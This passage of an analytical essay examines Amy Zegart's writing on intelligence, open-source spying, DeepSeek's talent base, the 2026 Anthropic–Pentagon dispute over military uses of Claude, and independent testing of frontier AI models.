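This argument follows from the drone study, since both are about which side can last longer. But a factory is expensive, and a government pays for it long before any war, so building one is a costly signal in Schelling's sense. It also shows that a country could keep fighting, though not necessarily that it would. Kratos would benefit from a campaign to build more drones.

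### *Spies, Lies, and Algorithms*

The UCLA course also gave Zegart the idea for *Spies, Lies, and Algorithms* (2022). Much of the book is an introduction to intelligence, with chapters on its history, traitors, covert action and why analysis goes wrong. Its newer argument is that technology is changing the agencies' work in five ways, which Zegart calls the five "mores".

There are more threats, because attackers no longer need to be nearby. In 2021 criminals hacked Colonial Pipeline's computers, and the company shut down a main supply of fuel to the East Coast. Events also move faster. President Kennedy had thirteen days in 1962 to decide what to do about Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Zegart thinks a president today might have minutes. There is also more data. Zegart says the amount on Earth doubles about every two years. Most of it is useless to spies, which makes the useful part harder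 to find.

Intelligence has more customers, meaning people outside government who need it to protect the country. According to Law & Liberty's review of the book, technology executives with security clearances now join secure calls for briefings from the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. The agencies also have more competitors. Stanford researchers without clearances have used commercial satellite images to investigate nuclear programmes in Iran and North Korea.

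Some of these changes make others worse, since analysts have more to read and less time to read it. Zegart wants the agencies to use AI, an obvious remedy, but she doubts that a president would act on a warning of war just because a computer had produced it. "Analysis isn't just about data," she told Stanford News. "It's also an act of persuasion." Her objection is about reasons more than accuracy, and it has weakened since 2022 because newer AI systems can explain their reasons at length, though a president would still have to decide whether to believe them.

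Reviewers have valued the book mainly as a teaching text. The Cipher Brief's *BOOK REVIEW* calls it a polished primer that also has questions for experienced officers, though it compares the opening to a graduate syllabus. NDU Press (2025) recommends it to military students as a "strategic warning". Lawfare's *Intelligence in the Digital Age* highlights Zegart's call for the agencies to work more closely with private companies.

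### An agency for open sources

Open-source intelligence comes from material that anyone can lawfully obtain, such as commercial satellite images, news reports and social media posts. One of Zegart's examples is the selfies that Russian soldiers posted in 2014 with Ukrainian highway signs behind them. She considers these selfies more important than any classified information about Russia's actions in Ukraine that year.

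Zegart made her fullest case for a separate open-source agency in "Open Secrets", an essay that *Foreign Affairs* published in December 2022. It opens with the war in Ukraine. CISAC's *Open Secrets* recounts that for weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion, Washington published detailed findings about troop movements and staged attacks that the Kremlin would use as an excuse to invade. Spy agencies normally hide such findings, but she thinks releasing them got the truth out before Russian lies could take hold.

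Zegart's case for a new agency builds on her earlier work on why agencies fail to adapt. The existing agencies were set up to collect secrets, so they reward people who find secrets and give open-source work less money and prestige. Their security rules also make it hard to bring in commercial software. Without a new agency, she writes in a passage quoted by Foreign Affairs (2023), "a culture of secrecy will continue to strangle" the adoption of such tools. An agency that worked mainly with public material could hire engineers without making them wait for a security clearance, and its staff could build careers on open sources. In a later version of the essay, Zegart (2023) argues that badly organised agencies will struggle however much money they receive.

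Ukraine is a weaker example than it seems, because much of what Washington published before the invasion came from secret sources. The episode shows the value of releasing secrets, not of doing without them. When others made similar claims that the war had shown secrecy to be outdated, War on the Rocks replied with a sceptical "Perhaps". Zegart does not want to abandon secrets. An earlier essay on the Hoover Institution's website says the agencies' strength is combining stolen information with open material and tailoring the result to policymakers' needs.

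That strength is also a reason to hesitate about a new agency. Someone would have to combine its findings with those of other agencies, and in *Spying Blind* Zegart showed how badly the CIA and the FBI shared information. The government added its eighteen intelligence organisations piecemeal after major failures, according to Cleveland Review of Books' *Renovating U.S. Intelligence*, and Zegart's proposal would add another. Her first book also implies that existing departments would have every reason to keep the new agency weak. She could answer that the Air Force did better after leaving the Army, but it already had planes, bases and powerful friends when it became independent.

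Intelligence practitioners have discussed two other options, buying open-source work from private companies and giving more resources to agencies' existing teams. Past experience supports Zegart's case against the second. Washington Examiner's *Are spy agencies ready for open-source intelligence?* traces calls for a bigger open-source role to 1991, when former CIA director Stansfield Turner made one, and says they achieved little. It also points out that the agencies apparently have no mechanism for testing which technologies work. A new agency would also need one.

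By 2026 the government had chosen to coordinate open-source work across existing agencies rather than create a separate one. The CIA has housed a central open-source unit since 2005, and in March 2024 it published a strategy for 2024 to 2026 jointly with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Under the strategy, agencies are to share the data they buy, coordinate what they collect, try new tools and train specialists. In 2025 the House Intelligence Committee set up a subcommittee on open-source intelligence. Without their own agency, open-source specialists still depend for money and promotion on organisations that mainly collect secrets.

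## AI, talent and the power of private companies

An open-source agency would have helped spies learn from people outside government. Zegart has also tried to bring outside knowledge directly to policymakers through the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, which the Hoover Institution and Stanford's School of Engineering produce. Its first co-chairs were Zegart, Rice, the economist John Taylor and the engineering dean, Jennifer Widom. Herbert Lin, her co-editor on *Bytes, Bombs, and Spies*, edited the first report. The Review covers ten fields, including AI, semiconductors, biotechnology and space, and explains how each works, where research is heading and which policy questions follow. It is meant for officials, legislators and business leaders who have to make decisions about technologies they never studied.

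The Review belongs to Hoover's Technology Policy Accelerator, which also publishes Zegart's research on AI. In her own writing, she argues that the United States is neglecting the knowledge and skilled people its power now depends on, and that private companies should not set the terms of national defence. More recently, she has discussed why frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, need independent testing.

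### Knowledge and national power

In "The Crumbling Foundations of American Strength" (*Foreign Affairs*, 2024), Zegart argued that countries used to draw their power mainly from things they could count, such as land, people and weapons. These still matter, she wrote, but power increasingly comes from technology and what people know. Knowledge is also harder to keep within a country's borders than an army, and in a later paper she called it "the ultimate portable weapon".

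Zegart thinks the United States is neglecting its schools and universities. American teenagers do poorly in mathematics compared with those in other rich countries, and universities can no longer afford the computers that AI research needs. Princeton planned to buy 300 advanced Nvidia chips, while Meta planned to buy 350,000. Meta is also American, so its lead over universities is a national weakness only if companies neglect research that universities would have done. She thinks they do, because basic research often takes decades to produce benefits and a company cannot keep all of them.

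In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that did about as well on reasoning tasks as OpenAI's o1, and Nvidia's shares lost $600 billion in value. Zegart and Emerson Johnston, then a master's student at Stanford, studied DeepSeek's staff, while most of the public debate was about its chips and training data.

Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, started with the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five research papers. They looked up each person in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of academic work that records authors' institutions at the time of publication. A computer program then put each person's institutions in date order to produce a rough career history, such as China, then the United States, then China again. Zegart and Johnston found institutions for 201 of the 223 people. Of these, 111 (55.2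 per cent) had belonged only to Chinese institutions. Another 49 had belonged to an American institution at some point, 31 of them for just one year.

Zegart and Johnston concluded that China can now train first-rate AI researchers without foreign help, and that American universities also train people who then take their skills back to China. Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (2025) gives a shorter version of the argument for policymakers. In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update by Zegart and Johnston, which added DeepSeek's next two papers. The "Key Team" in the table is the 31 people who worked on every paper.

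| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only Chinese affiliations | 111 (55.2%) | 145 (53.5%) |
| Any US affiliation | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Key Team, only Chinese affiliations | 14 of 28 | 10 of 31 |
| Median citations, all authors | 249 | 681 |

Johnston and Zegart write that the earlier findings hold and that "most have sharpened". The first claim is fair. At the earlier share of 55.2 per cent, about 150 people would have had entirely Chinese careers in 2026. The actual number was 145, and a difference of five people means little. But that share fell and the share with American experience rose, so the evidence that DeepSeek can do without foreign training got slightly weaker.

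The two samples also differ slightly, because the update used a stricter rule for including authors and lacked affiliations for 24 per cent of them, up from 10 per cent. Many of those with missing affiliations are probably junior staff who have published little and never worked abroad. If so, the true share with entirely Chinese careers is higher than 53.5 per cent.

The citation figures rose sharply, partly because other researchers quickly took up DeepSeek's own 2025 papers, as the update acknowledges. Citations of R1 are poor evidence of how experienced the team was when it built the model. The 2025 study had used citations to dispute the story that DeepSeek succeeded with untested young people, but its comparison with OpenAI was already weak. The median DeepSeek author had 249 citations, compared with 338 for OpenAI's o1 report. DeepSeek's median is higher only when its Key Team, at 501,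 is compared with OpenAI's whole list. The update gives the Key Team's earlier median as roughly 700, which doesn't match the 501 figure.

Some of the career histories look wrong. The 2025 study describes Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, as having moved back and forth between China and the United States, but the usual accounts have him studying at Zhejiang University and then running a hedge fund in Hangzhou. The list of American institutions includes Boston Children's Hospital, as someone's current affiliation, and ORCID, which issues identification numbers to researchers. OpenAlex has probably mixed up some of DeepSeek's staff with other people of the same name. The Key Team figures also look unreliable. Anyone on all seven papers was also on the first five, so these should be the same 31 people, yet the number with entirely Chinese careers fell from 14 to 10. Some may have moved abroad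 since, but more likely the records changed.

Mistakes of this kind give people foreign careers they never had, so they would make DeepSeek look less home-grown than it is. Other gaps would make it look more home-grown. OpenAlex has no record of a student who took a degree abroad and published nothing there, so the data can't establish that half of DeepSeek's researchers never left China for schooling. Some of the people counted as researchers also did other work. DeepSeek's V3 paper lists 197 authors, of whom 148 worked in research and engineering, and nearly all the rest labelled data or worked in business and compliance.

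The finding about American universities has a worse problem, because everyone in the sample had worked on papers for a Chinese company. According to the update, 70 per cent of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China, and most of the 13 who had spent at least five years in the United States went back. But a Chinese student who took a doctorate at Stanford and stayed in California to work for Google would not be in the sample. A study of how many Chinese researchers the United States loses would have to start with everyone who came and count those who left. Zegart's list of 23 missed chances before the September 11 attacks had a similar flaw, because she picked the cases by their outcome.

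Broader evidence supports Zegart more than her own study does. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, covers top AI researchers worldwide. According to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*, the share working in China rose from 27.1 per cent in 2022 to 40.6 per cent in 2025, while the American share fell from 46.4 to 34.2 per cent. Because these are shares of a world total, the number working in the United States may not have fallen, but China has overtaken it.

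However, skilled researchers have not been enough to put DeepSeek ahead. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* rates the company's April 2026 model below the leading American ones and reports that DeepSeek can't offer the most powerful version to most customers because it lacks the chips. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models, usually through distillation, which means training a new model on an existing one's answers. If the committee is right, DeepSeek's results are weaker evidence of its researchers' skill than they first seemed. This is consistent with Zegart's view that export controls on chips are "necessary but insufficient", but it suggests that the controls have done more than her emphasis on people implies.

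Zegart wants the United States to compete harder for foreign researchers and to improve science and mathematics teaching in its schools. In September 2026 she and Johnston followed the DeepSeek studies with a report on the whole American supply of scientists and engineers, and warned that the country's advantages over China were shrinking fast. Simon (2026), in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, also wants the country to stay open to foreign talent, but he objects to treating this as a race for individual scientists. He argues that policies justified by such a race have reduced the openness that gave the United States its edge. Zegart does not propose shutting Chinese students out, but when she and Johnston describe returning researchers as a "one-way knowledge transfer", they leave out the work those researchers did in America and make it easier for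 others to argue for keeping them out.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2024 the American AI company Anthropic agreed to supply its model, Claude, for classified work at the Pentagon. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, recounted the history in a March 2026 interview (Hoover Institution, 2026). The contract barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that find and kill a target without human involvement. In the summer of 2025 the Trump administration expanded the deal to as much as $200 million and kept both limits. That autumn a new Pentagon official, Emil Michael, reviewed the contract and decided that the military must be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic gave up many of its other restrictions but not these two.

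On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until that Friday to give in. If he didn't, Hegseth threatened to declare the company a "supply-chain risk", a label normally meant for firms with ties to foreign adversaries, and to use a law that can compel companies to work for the government. Amodei refused in a statement from Anthropic, but promised to help the Pentagon switch smoothly to another supplier if it wanted one. That Friday, according to Xinhua's *U.S. judge rules Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic unlawful* (2026), Hegseth announced that nobody who did business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The rule the Pentagon then issued was narrower and, in Ball's account, applied only to contractors' use of Claude in their work for the military.

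Zegart's essay "You Should Have Moral Qualms about Anthropic's Qualms" is dated the same Friday, 27 February. According to the Hoover Institution's *Hoover Daily Report* (2026), she argued that existing safeguards should have satisfied Anthropic, and that news reports had overlooked the dangers that the military might lose a vital tool and that a sole supplier could veto uses of a product the government had paid for. The economist David Henderson, in *Should People Be Free To Deal with the Department of War?*, quotes her central passage to dispute it. She asked whether one company, "elected by nobody, with its own normative agenda", should be "dictating the conditions" of the government's most essential job, protecting American lives. She admitted that democracy "often works slowly and poorly", but still wanted the nation to decide how to use AI ethically.

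Henderson, who is also at Hoover, replied that Anthropic had dictated nothing to the government. It had said what it would not sell, and the Pentagon was free to buy from someone else. He pointed out that no contractor is elected, including Kratos, on whose board Zegart sits. He compared the company to a young person who won't join the army for fear of how it might use him. He sees such refusals as a check on government, and sometimes a better one than voting, because a president can break a campaign promise but cannot fight without volunteers. He also noted that Zegart cited a news report on the dispute but left out a contradiction it described, which was that Hegseth was threatening both to ban Claude as a danger and to commandeer it as a necessity.

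Zegart's point about a sole supplier had some force in February, when Claude was the only large language model available on the Pentagon's classified systems, but it soon lost most of that force. OpenAI agreed to step in within days, and by September the Pentagon had moved 90 per cent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*. The danger would return if every leading company insisted on the same limits. Even then, according to Schneier on Security's *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest*, the Pentagon could fall back on the dozens of open-weight models it already runs, which anyone can download and operate without the maker's help.

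It also matters that two administrations had accepted the limits. An elected government may change its mind about a contract, but a supplier that holds it to the terms is not quite exercising a veto. OpenAI's arrangement may give a company more control, which should also concern anyone who shares Zegart's worry about unelected companies. As Ball describes it, OpenAI relies on technical safeguards instead of contract terms, so its model could judge whether a request amounts to mass surveillance and refuse it.

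Her claim that existing safeguards were enough is harder to defend. Ball gives the example of phone apps that sell their users' locations. The government can legally buy this data, and the law often doesn't count that as surveillance. Until recently, the analysis took so long that officials could study only a few important targets this way, but AI could do it for millions of people. The Federation of American Scientists' *What exactly does “all lawful use” of AI mean?* (2026) likewise warns that lawfulness will be an "increasingly shaky" minimum standard as AI improves. It adds that without enforceable safeguards, a company's own limits are mostly a signal. Zegart could answer that Congress should change the law, but she argued in *Eyes on Spies* that Congress supervises the intelligence agencies badly and has little reason to improve. Her own research therefore gives Anthropic a reason not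 to wait for Congress.

Ball comes close to agreeing with Zegart that a company should not have this much say over defence, while still thinking the Pentagon behaved badly. He grants, for the sake of argument, that the Pentagon may insist on all lawful uses, but he objects to the punishment. In his summary, the government was telling a company that if it refused the terms, "we'll set out to destroy your company". Schneier on Security is harder on Anthropic and calls Amodei's stance "primarily posturing", since the company knew what it was getting into when it took the military's money. It also says the Pentagon can't be trusted to act in the public interest.

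On 27 August a federal judge, Rita Lin, permanently blocked the supply-chain designation, according to a Reuters report quoted in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026). A CNN report quoted in the same piece said she thought the military should have wide latitude in choosing its suppliers, but found that it had punished Anthropic in "unlawful retaliation in violation of the First Amendment" and denied the company the due process required by the Fifth Amendment. Lin also found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security, according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). Her ruling deals with the punishment and leaves Zegart's question open, since companies may still set limits and the Pentagon may still refuse to buy from those that do.

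### Independent testing and a technological Pearl Harbor

Zegart discussed the power of AI companies again in her October 2026 interview with Colin Kahl, the director of FSI. According to Morgan, they talked about why frontier models need independent testing and the lessons about concentrated corporate power from a hack that summer involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Zegart worries that companies now know more about the most advanced technology than the government does. She thinks this leaves blind spots in national defence and could expose the country to a technological "Pearl Harbor" from a rival such as China.

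The argument for outside testing is that a company has a reason to find its model safe after spending heavily on it, and officials who can't examine the model have to take the company's word. Suitable testers are hard to find because they need expert staff and access to the models, and the companies have most of both. Government testers would be independent of the companies, but after the Anthropic ruling a company might reasonably fear that officials would use a bad result to punish it. Testing also has technical limits, and the House Homeland Security Committee warns that Chinese models can differ from others in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss.

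DeepSeek is the closest thing so far to the surprise Zegart fears, though the damage was to share prices. The company had been publishing its methods for a year before it released R1, and it had released the paper on V3, the model R1 was built on, a month earlier. Anyone who read these papers closely had some warning, so better open-source intelligence might have helped more than spies. American models have stayed ahead since then, and a rival that depends on copying them is not well placed to leap ahead suddenly. It could still surprise the United States by putting slightly weaker technology to military use faster. Zegart has criticised that kind of American slowness since her first book.

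The House committee's findings suggest a slower danger. Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best models, and much of that use is hard to track. The committee's chairmen compare them to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Small American phone companies kept buying that equipment after the House Intelligence Committee warned about it in 2012, and Congress later had to spend billions of dollars to remove it.
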